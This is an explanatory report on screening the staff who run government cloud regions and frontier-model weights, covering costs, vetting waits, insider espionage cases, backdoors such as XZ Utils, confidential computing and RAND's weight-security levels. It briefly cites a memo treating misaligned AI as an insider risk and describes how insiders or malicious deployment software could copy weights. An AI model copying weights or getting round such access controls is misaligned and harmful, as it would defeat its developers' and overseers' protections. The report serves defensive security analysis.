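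The survey also leaves out engineers who have no clearance, so it cannot directly measure how much a clearance adds to pay. The nearest comparison is with people who still have a clearance but no longer work in a cleared job. They averaged $98,054, while contractors in the survey averaged $129,264, or 32% more. But people who leave cleared work may also change occupation or have less experience, and ClearanceJobs did not adjust for either. A provider that budgeted for a 32% premium would probably overestimate the cost.

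The premium may be even smaller at IL4 and IL5, where engineers need a Tier 3 investigation but no clearance. Respondents in public-trust posts, the category closest to many IL4 jobs before Release 7, earned an average of only $103,192.

### How many people a region needs

Staffing night shifts can cost more than the pay premium. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider wants two screened specialists on duty at all times in each of twelve specialties, such as storage, databases and networking.

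Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours of work a year. A full-time employee on a 40-hour week has 2,080 paid hours a year, but holidays, illness and training might reduce this to 1,800 hours on duty. Each seat needs 8,760 ÷ 1,800, or about 4.9 people. Filling two seats in each of twelve specialties, or 24 seats, takes about 117 people.

IT staff with at least five years' experience earned an average of $115,602 a year in the ClearanceJobs survey. At that rate, 117 people would earn about $13.5 million a year. Managers, training and secure offices would add to this cost, and a large cloud company might have to pay more than the average.

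Most of these people would have little to do at night. If each specialty had one fault a week that took ten hours of work, its staff would spend about 3% of their hours on duty fixing faults. An ordinary region avoids much of this idle time because engineers in Dublin, Seattle and Sydney can each cover their own daytime hours, and the same engineers look after many regions. AWS requires its GovCloud administrators to work in the United States, so it needs Americans on shift or on call overnight.

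The provider can reduce the number in two main ways:

| Arrangement | People needed | What the provider gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists per specialty on duty at all hours | 117 | Money, and the work these people could do elsewhere |
| Five specialists per specialty, with two on duty in working hours and one on call otherwise | 60 | Speed at night, and a second person to check risky commands |
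| Four pools that each cover three specialties, with two people per pool on duty at all hours | 39 | Detailed knowledge of each service |

On-call duty works well when engineers can log in from home, but for an air-gapped region they have to drive to a secure site first, which may delay work on an outage by an hour. Each engineer in the example would be on call every fifth week. With three engineers per specialty, the provider would need only 36, but each would be on call every third week, and a single resignation would leave two people to cover every night.

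Pooling reduces the number further, but a generalist who covers storage, databases and backup is less likely to fix a difficult fault. The provider might therefore need help from unscreened specialists more often.

The full payroll also overstates the extra cost, because US citizens can work on the ordinary cloud as well. A database specialist, for example, could spend a quiet week improving the worldwide product. If the provider already employs enough US citizens in that specialty, its main extra costs are screening, night shifts and any pay premium. Hiring a new team for the government region would cost much more.

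### Was citizen-only staffing too expensive?

Indy Crowley, the former Microsoft manager who promoted digital escorts, told ProPublica that hiring US citizens broadly to maintain the federal cloud would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive for the government. Given that expense, he said, "you find what's good enough."

Escorts looked cheaper. Fifty working full time at the advertised starting wage of $18 an hour would together earn less than $2 million a year, compared with $13.5 million for the 117 specialists in the example. Microsoft also had to pay the foreign engineers, but it already employed them to run its ordinary cloud.

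AWS's experience counts against Crowley's claim. AWS says that only US citizens administer GovCloud, and it sells servers there at prices in the middle of its own range. It has offered a region restricted to US persons since 2011, about five years before Microsoft began using escorts. At least one large provider could apparently staff a region this way at a price that government customers would accept.

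The comparison is imperfect because AWS's claim covers only who administers the systems. Until June 2026, AWS sent some GovCloud support cases to engineers abroad, which presumably saved some of the cost of staffing specialists at night. Microsoft may also have needed more specialties, because it sells email and office software as well as servers.

Neither company has published figures that would settle the question. But Crowley argued that the cost would be prohibitive for the government, which is a much stronger claim than that it would reduce Microsoft's profit or slow its expansion. Even at five times the estimate in the staffing example, the payroll would be less than $70 million a year, and a provider could spread it over every customer in the region. Crowley was probably right that citizens would cost more, but AWS's prices make it hard to believe that the government could not have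 afforded them.

### The price of an investigation

The government's fee for investigating an engineer is small compared with her salary. DCSA (2025) set the prices below, which take effect on 1 October 2026. The Pentagon's price includes adjudication, the final decision on the person.

| Investigation | Civilian agencies | Pentagon, with adjudication | Priority service, civilian / Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
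| Tier 2 | $455 | $735 | $491 / $794 |
| Tier 3 | $455 | $735 | Not available |
| Tier 4 | $4,460 | $4,810 | $4,817 / $5,195 |
| Tier 5 | $5,890 | $6,240 | $6,361 / $6,739 |

Tier 2 and Tier 3 investigations cost the same, so the Pentagon did not make each new investigation more expensive when it raised its minimum to Tier 3 in June 2026. Providers may need more investigations, though. An agency cannot pay for a faster Tier 3 investigation, so spending more will not solve an urgent shortage of staff at that level.

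Some applicants cost more to screen. DCSA charges an extra $990 if it has to make inquiries abroad and $1,056 if something in the records requires a detailed interview. The Pentagon would pay $2,781 in total for Tier 3 screening of an engineer who needs both. DCSA is also introducing a moderate-tier investigation that includes these extras, at $1,120 with adjudication.

Tier 3 investigations for all 117 people in the staffing example would cost the Pentagon about $86,000 at the basic price, and Tier 5 investigations would cost about $730,000. Continuous vetting afterwards costs $94.80 per person a year. DCSA bills the agency that orders the investigation.

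### How long new staff wait

Delay costs more than the investigation itself. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, from the Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials who oversee federal vetting, gives recent vetting times across the government. ClearanceJobs reports the times for applicants from private companies, which DCSA presented to an advisory committee.

| Stage | Secret or other moderate-risk cases | Top Secret or other high-risk cases |
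|---|---|---|
| Investigation alone, all cases, April–June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days |
| Investigation alone, fastest 90%, April–June 2026 | 49 days | 67 days |
| Whole process, government-wide, fastest 90%, January–March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Whole process, defence industry, all cases, mid-2026 | 197 days | 243 days |

The clearance times for industry applicants are the most relevant to a cloud company that needs cleared staff. Adjudication accounts for most of the wait. It takes 117 days for a Secret clearance, about twice as long as the investigation. A provider that plans only for the investigation would expect its new engineer months before the clearance is granted.

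These figures are much higher than the government-wide ones partly because they include the slowest 10% of cases, so they do not prove that companies wait twice as long as agencies. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) also found significant problems with the government's clearance figures. Neither source separately reports the wait for an IL4 engineer who needs a Tier 3 investigation but no clearance, which may be different.

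Waits could soon grow again. DCSA's backlog rose from about 101,000 cases to 121,000 in the second quarter of 2026, and the Performance Accountability Council warns that this could slow investigations. The council's target for the whole process is 40 days for moderate-risk cases and 75 for high-risk ones.

If the provider hires a database engineer at $115,602 a year and she waits 197 days for a Secret clearance, it would pay her about $62,000 before she could work on the classified region. She can work on the ordinary cloud meanwhile, so the provider does not lose the whole amount, but another cleared engineer still has to cover her shifts. If 12 of the 117 specialists left in a year and every replacement waited that long, the region would lose the equivalent of more than six full-time workers.

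An agency can shorten the wait by making a preliminary determination, which lets someone start work after the first checks while the full investigation continues. In April–June 2026, these determinations took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk cases and 24 days for high-risk ones. About 80% of workers can start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, although only about half of agencies supplied data. The customer accepts more risk, because the full investigation may find something the first checks missed.

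The fastest option is to hire someone who already has a clearance. Within the Pentagon, DCSA can transfer an existing determination to a new organisation in about two days, which makes a cleared applicant available roughly six months sooner than an uncleared one. This helps explain why classified cloud jobs so often require an active clearance, and why an employer might pay a premium for it.

Hiring someone from another provider fills one vacancy but creates another there. In the ClearanceJobs survey, 78% of respondents were at least somewhat likely to change jobs within a year. Many of them will stay, but a provider with only three people in a specialty cannot ignore the risk of losing one, especially as the rules forbid it to keep a reserve of cleared staff.

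### Products that arrive late or never

Government customers have fewer server types to choose from. CloudPrice lists 772 of AWS's 1,424 types (54%) in the western GovCloud region and 561 (39%) in the eastern one. It lists 890 of Azure's 1,602 types (56%) in the Arizona government region. Some of the largest gaps are in AWS's new eighth-generation servers and in the Azure series that customers use for scientific and engineering calculations.

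These percentages exaggerate the effect of government restrictions, because ordinary regions do not offer every type either. It would be fairer to compare a government region with a commercial one of similar size. Both GovCloud regions have the same staffing rule, so the large difference between them suggests that demand and the age of the site matter.

AI models can also reach GovCloud late. In January 2026, AWS began letting GovCloud customers reserve capacity for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they could use the model by then (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Reserved Tier available now for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, 2026). Anthropic later listed a GovCloud price for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for the newer Opus 4.7. If the list was complete, government customers were then one version behind.

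A government cloud region may also lack some services and features. Microsoft aims to offer the same services in Azure Government as in its global cloud, but it publishes a long list of exceptions. For example, Azure Government has no Azure Active Directory B2C, which lets members of the public sign in to an organisation's website. It also lacks Advanced Threat Protection for MySQL databases, which warns customers of suspicious activity. An agency that moves to Azure Government may therefore have to replace a security tool it used before.

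Customers have to spend time on these differences. Most of Microsoft's technical instructions assume that the reader uses the global cloud, so the company tells developers to review sample code and settings before building in Azure Government. Customers also cannot move their existing monitoring logs from the global cloud to Azure Government.

Staffing probably causes some of the delay. Before a provider launches a new database in a citizen-only region, it needs screened staff who can run and repair it, while in an ordinary region the team that built the database can do this from the first day. Pradeep Nair said that escorts got Microsoft to market faster, which implies that a fully screened team would have taken longer. But a new product may also have to wait for hardware, a security authorisation or enough customers to justify the work. Providers do not publish how much each factor contributes,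 so an AI developer cannot tell from the missing products how much a nationality rule would slow its own releases.

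## How much protection does screening the staff give?

A nationality rule makes it harder for a foreign government to control the people who run a cloud region. It gives little protection against a citizen who steals data for money or deletes it in anger, and none against a hacker who can get the data without an operator's help. The best public evidence on disloyal insiders comes from a Pentagon research centre's study of 209 Americans involved in espionage, about two-thirds of whom held a security clearance when they began.

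### What a nationality rule can stop

A foreign government has the most power over people within its borders. China's security services can order an engineer in Shanghai to copy a file, and she may have no safe way to refuse. They cannot detain an engineer in Seattle, even if she is a Chinese citizen. This protection depends on where the staff work, so a US citizen living in Shanghai is exposed too. AWS guards against this by keeping its GovCloud administrators in the United States, but Microsoft's promise does not include a location requirement.

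Governments can also put pressure on an engineer's relatives. A nationality rule is a rough guide to this risk, because a naturalised American may have parents in Shanghai and a foreign engineer may have no family there. The questionnaire for a Tier 3 investigation is more precise because it covers each applicant's foreign relatives and contacts.

The rule also makes it harder to plant an agent. If a provider runs its systems from an office in Shanghai, Chinese intelligence can send someone to apply for a job there. To get an agent onto the staff of a US-person region, it has to find an eligible person who can pass the investigation.

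Governments sometimes get a recruited spy through screening. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how Cuban intelligence recruited an American, Walter Kendall Myers, and told him to look for a job in Washington with access to secrets. He joined the State Department and obtained a Top Secret clearance. Myers and his wife, Gwendolyn, spied for Cuba for about 30 years before the FBI arrested them in June 2009.

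Staff who live in the United States are also easier to prosecute, although the threat of prosecution deters them less if they can leave in time. Marta Velazquez, a US government lawyer indicted in 2004 as a Cuban agent, had already moved to Sweden, from which she could not be extradited.

### What the espionage studies found

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) keeps a database of Americans involved in espionage. Herbig's study for the centre covers 209 people whose espionage began between 1947 and 2015. Most were convicted, but she also included some who escaped conviction despite clear evidence against them, such as defectors. All were US citizens, because the database covers only Americans.

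The percentages below are shares of the people in each group. One person can have several motives.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 51 (75%) | 50 (68%) | 37 (55%) |
| Held no clearance | 12 (18%) | 21 (28%) | 29 (43%) |
| Clearance unknown | 5 (7%) | 3 (4%) | 1 (1%) |
| Worked as government contractors | 8 (12%) | 8 (11%) | 14 (21%) |
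| Money among their motives | 41 (60%) | 58 (78%) | 37 (55%) |
| Divided loyalties among their motives | 17 (25%) | 18 (24%) | 30 (45%) |
| Disgruntlement among their motives | 17 (25%) | 22 (30%) | 20 (30%) |

The falling share of people with clearances does not show that vetting improved. The latest group includes more people accused of crimes that need not involve classified information, such as breaking export law or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Many of the 62 people without a clearance also had some connection to secrets, including 21 who had an accomplice with classified access and 10 who relied on their memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see.

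Foreign ties have become more common among the offenders. PERSEREC reported in a 2008 study that people who began spying after 1990 were more likely than their predecessors to be naturalised citizens. PERSEREC identified divided loyalty as the only or main motive in about half of the cases since 1990, compared with fewer than one in five before, according to History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*. But 65% of American spies were still native-born, according to Secrecy News's summary of the study.

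A citizen-only rule does not address this trend, because naturalised citizens qualify for the jobs. People born in the US can also have "divided loyalties". Herbig uses the Myerses as an example because they believed in the Cuban revolution, although Kendall Myers came from a wealthy American family.

Manuel Rocha, a Colombian-born US diplomat, was exposed in 2023 as a long-serving Cuban agent. *The Rocha Spy Case*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, calls for officials with two nationalities to give up the second one before they can hold a clearance. Making Rocha give up Colombian citizenship would have done nothing about his secret loyalty to Cuba.

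Herbig's data have serious limits. She relied mainly on public sources, so the study leaves out spies who were never caught and cases the government kept quiet. The groups are small, and the researchers had to infer people's motives from press reports and court records. Because the database covers only citizens, it also can't show whether foreign staff would have been more dangerous, which a cloud provider would most like to know.

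### Insiders who had access

Brian Orr's job resembled that of a cloud administrator. He was a civilian computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory in New York State, with a Top Secret clearance to work on the network that controls military satellites. When he lost his access in 2011, he retired and took technical data that could have helped someone disrupt the satellites. According to Herbig, he sold two thumb drives of data for $5,000 to an FBI agent posing as a representative of China. In September 2014, a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison.

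Edward Snowden was a US citizen with a Top Secret clearance who had administered systems for the National Security Agency as a contractor. In 2013 he leaked a large collection of the agency's documents to journalists. He said he wanted to expose government surveillance, a motive that investigators would be unlikely to find in his credit report or police record. US prosecutors charged him that June, but he went to Russia and has not stood trial.

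Vetting after the initial investigation depends partly on what employees report about themselves. Benjamin Bishop, a retired army officer who worked as a defence contractor in Hawaii, had a Top Secret clearance with SCI access and had to disclose his foreign contacts. He met a Chinese graduate student in 2011, became her lover and gave her classified information. He hid the relationship by giving her a man's name on the disclosure form. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 87 months in September 2014.

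A more thorough check would probably have screened out the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion of U.S. Government Databases* records that both pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access a government computer without authorisation, among other crimes. They later worked as engineers for a company that served more than 45 federal agencies. Axios' *Virginia brothers arrested for allegedly tampering with government databases* (2025) identifies the company as Opexus.

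Opexus hired the brothers in 2023 and 2024 after seven-year background checks, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*. They had pleaded guilty just before that period. Microsoft's check on new Azure staff also covers seven years of criminal history. A Tier 3 investigation, which includes FBI fingerprint records, should have found the convictions.

Sohaib told Bloomberg that Opexus had hired him on the understanding that he would get certain clearances, which he never received. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's investigation, reports that the brothers' criminal records came to light when Opexus wanted Sohaib to work with the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC required a background check, found the records and warned Opexus.

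Opexus fired both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. It locked Sohaib out of its systems but forgot to lock out Muneeb, according to Sims in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*. The Justice Department says the brothers deleted about 96 databases of government information over the next few hours. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated soon afterwards, counted just over 30. Muneeb also copied 1,805 files to a USB drive more than an hour after Opexus fired him.

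Muneeb pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud on 15 April 2026, although Sims reports that Muneeb later wrote letters from prison trying to withdraw the plea. On 7 May 2026, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. His sentencing was originally due on 9 September. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, a case page updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 but does not specify which brother it is for.

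The prosecutors' account of the crime mentions no foreign government, so a rule designed to keep out foreign influence would not have addressed the problem. Opexus needed a fuller criminal-record check and a reliable way to cut off employees' access before firing them. It had a FedRAMP certification, which requires contractors to have personnel screening policies, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Seeks Answers on OPEXUS Cyber Breach, Calls for More Safeguards*. How much protection such a policy gives depends on the checks the company carries out under it.

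### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

Individual cases show that screening can fail, but not how often. To calculate a failure rate, a provider needs to know both how many people it screened and how many of them did harm.

Suppose a provider employs 10,000 screened engineers, four of whom steal data, and 500 unscreened engineers, one of whom does. The theft rate is 0.04% among the screened engineers and 0.2% among the unscreened ones. Counting thefts alone would make screening look useless, because the screened engineers account for four of the five. The comparison of rates is also fragile, because one more thief among the unscreened engineers would double their rate.

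People with clearances would make up a large share of known spies even if vetting worked well, because they handle more secrets and so have more chances to betray them. Employers may also watch cleared staff more closely and catch more of the spies among them. Nobody can count the thefts that screening prevented by rejecting applicants or discouraging them from applying.

The same problem prevents a firm conclusion about Microsoft's escorted foreign engineers, because the total number of sessions is not public.

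### The 2023 theft of officials' email

Screening helps only against attacks that involve the staff. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts in Microsoft's cloud without help from the staff who run it. The accounts belonged to more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The stolen emails included the roughly 60,000 from the State Department mentioned earlier.

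The hackers used a stolen signing key. When someone logs in to an email account, an identity service gives her browser a token, which works like a temporary pass. The service signs the token with a secret key, and the mail server checks the signature before it opens the mailbox. Anyone who has the key can forge a token for someone else's account.

Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook.com addresses, and should have retired it before the attack. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's software, the mail servers also accepted tokens signed with this key for company and government accounts. The hackers could forge a token in an official's name and read her email over the internet without her password or any help from Microsoft's staff.

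The State Department discovered the theft in June 2023 because its own security team had set up an alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the federal body that investigated, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that the company still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. A careless or dishonest employee may have played some part in the key's loss. But once the hackers had the key, the tokens they forged with it would have worked even if every operator at Microsoft had been a loyal US citizen.

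Separating the government region's login system from the commercial one, as AWS does for GovCloud, would help more against this kind of attack. The provider would still have to protect the region's own keys and fix flaws in how its servers check them.

### Software from a worldwide workforce

Engineers around the world write much of the software that government regions run. Indy Crowley used this fact to defend Microsoft's escorts, but it could also support a stricter policy of letting only screened staff write the code.

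There is a good case for treating code as seriously as live access. A program can have more power over a server than the administrator who installs it, and it keeps that power long after a support session ends. A programmer can also disguise a deliberate weakness as an honest mistake. In March 2024, a software engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in many Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had worked on the project for about two years and earned its maintainer's trust before adding the backdoor.

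But code gives defenders more time than a live session does, because they can test it before they install it. In the XZ case, the engineer noticed that logins had become slightly slower and raised the alarm before most organisations had installed the dangerous version.

Live access is also better for spying than writing code that runs in the region. Someone who is logged in can look around, notice a valuable file and decide what to do next, while a programmer has to plan in advance both the theft and a way to get the data out. In an air-gapped region with a one-way link for updates, malicious code could destroy files but could not easily send them to its author. In an IL5 region connected to other networks, the code might be able to send them out unless the provider blocks the connection.

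The two kinds of access are therefore not equally dangerous, but how much they differ in danger depends on the provider's review of the code. The difference almost disappears when a digital escort runs an untested script from an unscreened engineer.

Restricting who may write the code would also leave a large gap. In 2020, investigators found that Russian hackers had broken into SolarWinds, a software company in Texas, and added malicious code to one of its updates. As many as 18,000 customers, including US government agencies, installed the update. The hackers weren't SolarWinds employees, so the nationality of the company's programmers made no difference.

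### Designs that keep operators away from the data

Some newer designs try to make it technically impossible for an operator of any nationality to read customer data. This goes further than just-in-time access or Customer Lockbox, which let operators see the data, but only after approval.

AWS's Nitro System does this for virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent. A program called a hypervisor usually runs several of them on one physical server. In older designs, an administrator could log in to the server's management software and potentially read a virtual machine's memory. AWS moved most of the management work onto separate hardware cards and reduced the hypervisor to a small program that no one can log in to. Administrators can send it only a limited set of commands, which AWS logs, and none lets them read a virtual machine's memory.

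AWS promises this in its service terms, and NCC Group, a security company that AWS hired, reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap that contradicted AWS's claims. The customer still has to trust AWS, because AWS writes the software for the Nitro hardware and can update it. The protection covers the virtual machine but not every service built on top of it. In a managed database service, for example, AWS's own software processes the data inside the virtual machine.

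Customers can also control the encryption keys. Suppose a contractor stores a missile drawing in the cloud. The storage service encrypts the drawing with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key. To open the drawing, the service needs the holder of the master key to decrypt the data key. The contractor can keep the master key in the provider's secure hardware and set rules for its use, or keep it on equipment outside the cloud. If the master key is outside the cloud, the contractor can refuse all further decryption requests, and an operator who copies the stored file gets only encrypted data.

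Keeping the master key outside the cloud does not protect the drawing while a program is using it. It also probably would not have stopped the 2023 email theft. The mail servers accepted the forged tokens as the officials' own, so they would have requested the keys and decrypted the messages as usual. It also creates a new risk, because a contractor who loses the key loses the data.

Encrypted memory protects data while the server is using it. AMD and Intel make processors that encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, and some of Nvidia's AI chips have similar protection. The program can work with the missile drawing as normal, but an administrator who copies the server's memory gets only scrambled data.

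The contractor can combine this with a key it holds itself. When the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates and signs a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. This signed statement is called an attestation. The contractor's key server releases the key to the virtual machine only if the signature comes from a genuine chip and the fingerprint matches the approved software. The virtual machine then decrypts the drawing inside the protected memory. If an operator has changed the software, the fingerprint does not match and the server withholds the key.

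The approved software can still have a flaw that leaks the drawing. The hardware can fail too, especially if an attacker can touch it. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached a cheap device between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and could use them to forge attestations. A technician in a data centre could attach such a device much more easily than a hacker on the internet.

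### What screening still adds

These designs reduce the number of people a customer has to trust with its data, but the customer must still trust the people who write and sign the software for the Nitro cards, approve the fingerprints that a key server accepts, and look after the master keys. One dishonest person in these jobs could undermine the protection for many customers, so a provider has good reason to screen these staff thoroughly and require a second person to approve their work. Data-centre technicians need screening too, because they can tamper with the hardware.

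Operators can also do damage without reading any data. The Akhter brothers deleted databases, which encryption does not prevent. An administrator who cannot see inside a virtual machine may still be able to shut it down or erase its disk. Screening reduces this risk somewhat, and backups that the same administrator cannot delete reduce it more.

Some repairs still require an engineer to see the data. If a payroll database has a damaged record, its owner may have to let a support engineer look at that record, and the engineer's trustworthiness then matters as much as it would in an ordinary cloud.

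The law may require screening even where the technology makes it less useful. The arms-export rules give less reason to exclude a foreign operator who has no keys or other means of reading an export-controlled file. But at IL4 and IL5, DISA bars foreign persons from the systems as well as the data, so encrypting the memory would not allow a Pentagon provider to admit them.

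## Which jobs around frontier model weights could be restricted in this way?

The easiest jobs for an AI developer to reserve for screened US persons would be those administering the storage, encryption keys, logins and software releases for its strongest models. About 30 people could do this work at one company. Research jobs would be much harder to restrict because researchers use the weights every day and many of them come from abroad.

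### Who holds the weights in a government region?

Frontier models already run in government regions, so these regions show how a developer and a cloud company can divide control of the weights. AWS offers its own models in GovCloud, along with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. According to AWS, GovCloud had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by May 2026. AWS added Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day Anthropic released it (AWS, 2026), so a new model can reach GovCloud without delay. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models in Azure Government and runs them on its own servers.

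Models also run on classified networks. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026), a memo from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that AI models now operate at IL6 and a higher level, IL7.

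AWS, rather than the developer, controls the copy of each model that GovCloud customers rent through Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* explains that after a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software into an account that the Bedrock team owns and operates. There is one such account for each developer in each region, and the developer has no access to it. Anthropic engineers therefore cannot log in to the GovCloud copy of Claude, whatever their nationality.

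AWS also promises in its GovCloud announcement that no operator, at AWS or at the developer, can access prompts, answers or model weights "during inference", meaning while the model is answering requests. It says the newer software behind Bedrock gives operators no technical means of reaching customer data. But the promise about weights does not cover them in storage or in transit. Someone at AWS has to install each new version of the model and decide which software may decrypt it.

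The promise has an exception for prompts. For some models, customers must let AWS keep their data and share it with the model's developer, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Fable 5.1 is in a category of Claude models with extra rules on data retention and safety review. However, AWS and Anthropic have designed an arrangement that will let eligible customers keep the data in a cloud environment they control.

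A lawsuit has revealed more about the classified networks. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company objected to the use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might use a software update to interfere with military operations. Anthropic told an appeals court that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is in the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. An Anthropic executive said that a contractor manages the isolated system and that the Pentagon would have to approve and install any change itself, according to a summary in AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals*. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that the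 government did not dispute at a hearing that Anthropic loses control of a deployed model, but said an audit was under way.

Restricting who administers a deployed copy of a model does not restrict who trained it, and the developer still shapes the model before handing it over. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, partly because the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A month earlier, a judge in California had ruled the opposite way in a parallel case and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*.

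GovCloud's citizen-only rule also protects customer data much better than it protects the weights. AWS keeps copies of many of the same models in its ordinary regions, where the rule does not apply, and a thief needs only one copy. To protect its weights through staff screening, a developer would have to screen staff everywhere the weights are stored, including at the cloud companies that rent out the model.

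### What RAND recommended

Much of the debate about access to weights goes back to the research organisation RAND. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and in government, and defined five security levels (SL) for protecting weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. These levels are unrelated to the Pentagon's impact levels.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions on staff and access |
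|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access only to what a job requires, with a log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, with a log of every sensitive interaction |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | An insider-threat programme, approval by several people for sensitive access, and software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, a stronger insider-threat programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity |
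| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised physical access for everyone, and protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/SCI information |

RAND's security levels start to address insiders only at SL3, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2. RAND's overviews of the levels contain no nationality test. SL4 requires compliance with FedRAMP High, but a cloud can meet that standard without limiting its staff to US persons. A company could read the Top Secret standard at SL5 as requiring staff with clearances, which would in practice mean US citizens.

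RAND urged developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and to give fewer people access. Some experts insisted that a company cannot secure its weights without cutting this group aggressively, for example to the "low tens", while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

Part of this disagreement depends on what "access" means. A researcher can send questions to a model, or train it further on new data, through software that never gives her the file. RAND calls such software an interface and argues that it lets a company restrict access with less harm to productivity. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work at AI companies would not require direct read access to a frontier model's full weights, and that the strictest rules would affect only small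 groups.

### What developers disclose about access

Developers describe some of their controls on model weights but reveal little about the staff who have access. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it required two people to authorise access to model weights and had begun limiting how fast data could leave its systems. These measures were part of ASL-3, a standard in Anthropic's safety policy that was not then intended to stop sophisticated insiders. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had reduced the number of staff who could see sensitive projects, moved some of its technology to offline systems and introduced fingerprint checks for certain rooms.

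Neither account gives the number of people who can copy the weights or explains how the company vets them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any developer has limited that number to the low tens, and they can't easily judge overall security either. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) guessed that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. He had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, but his estimate is more than two years old and he made it from outside the companies.

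### Mapping the jobs

The people who could threaten the weights are mainly those who can open or copy the file and those who can grant access to it. People in the second group can often grant access to themselves, and an administrator who can do that needs almost as much screening as one who already has access.

The table compares the jobs in a typical design, in which the developer stores the weights encrypted. A company can change most of the answers by redesigning its systems.

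| Job | Can read the weights? | Can grant access? | Nearest cloud role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage or cluster administrator | Usually, because the servers decrypt the file to run the model | Often, by changing file permissions | Administrator of a region's servers |
| Key custodian | Not without the encrypted file | Yes, by changing who may use the key | Operator of a key-management service |
| Identity administrator | Not directly | Yes, by creating or altering a login | Member of the team that runs GovCloud's separate login system |
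| Deployment engineer | Often, because she installs the software that loads the weights | Indirectly, by releasing software that sends a copy elsewhere | Engineer who installs updates in a classified region |
| Data-centre technician | Only by tampering with the hardware or taking an unencrypted disk | No | Data-centre technician |
| Researcher | Yes with direct file access, no if a well-designed interface is the only route | Normally no | The customer's own analyst |

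Cluster administrators manage the large groups of linked servers on which a developer trains and runs its models. Their job is the closest match to the work that AWS reserves for US citizens in GovCloud, because they keep machines working for other people and can do much of this without knowing what the machines contain.

Deployment engineers are easier to overlook than storage administrators. They release new versions of the program that answers customers' questions. That program has to load the weights, so a harmful version could copy them to another server while appearing to work normally. A company that screened its storage administrators but not its deployment engineers would still be exposed to this kind of theft.

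Technicians present a different problem because the developer may not employ them. A developer that rents a data centre depends on the owner to screen the technicians.

### An invented company

Tarn AI is an invented company with 1,200 employees, and the weights of its strongest model fill two terabytes. At first, 200 people can copy the weights or give themselves the ability to do so. The company decides to limit this access to a small group of screened US persons.

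Tarn first deletes the copies of the weights that researchers have made on their own clusters. It keeps the remaining copies in one storage system and builds an interface that lets researchers question the model, train it on new data and measure what happens inside it, but not download the weights. This takes all 140 researchers off the list.

The company then separates the servers that hold the weights from its other servers, so that most of its administrators no longer need access. It wants two storage and cluster administrators and two deployment engineers on duty at all times, so that one person in each pair can check the other's commands. Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes about 4.9 people, as calculated earlier, so these four seats require 20. Five key custodians and five identity administrators take turns on call.

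| Job | People with access before | People with access after |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 140 | 0 |
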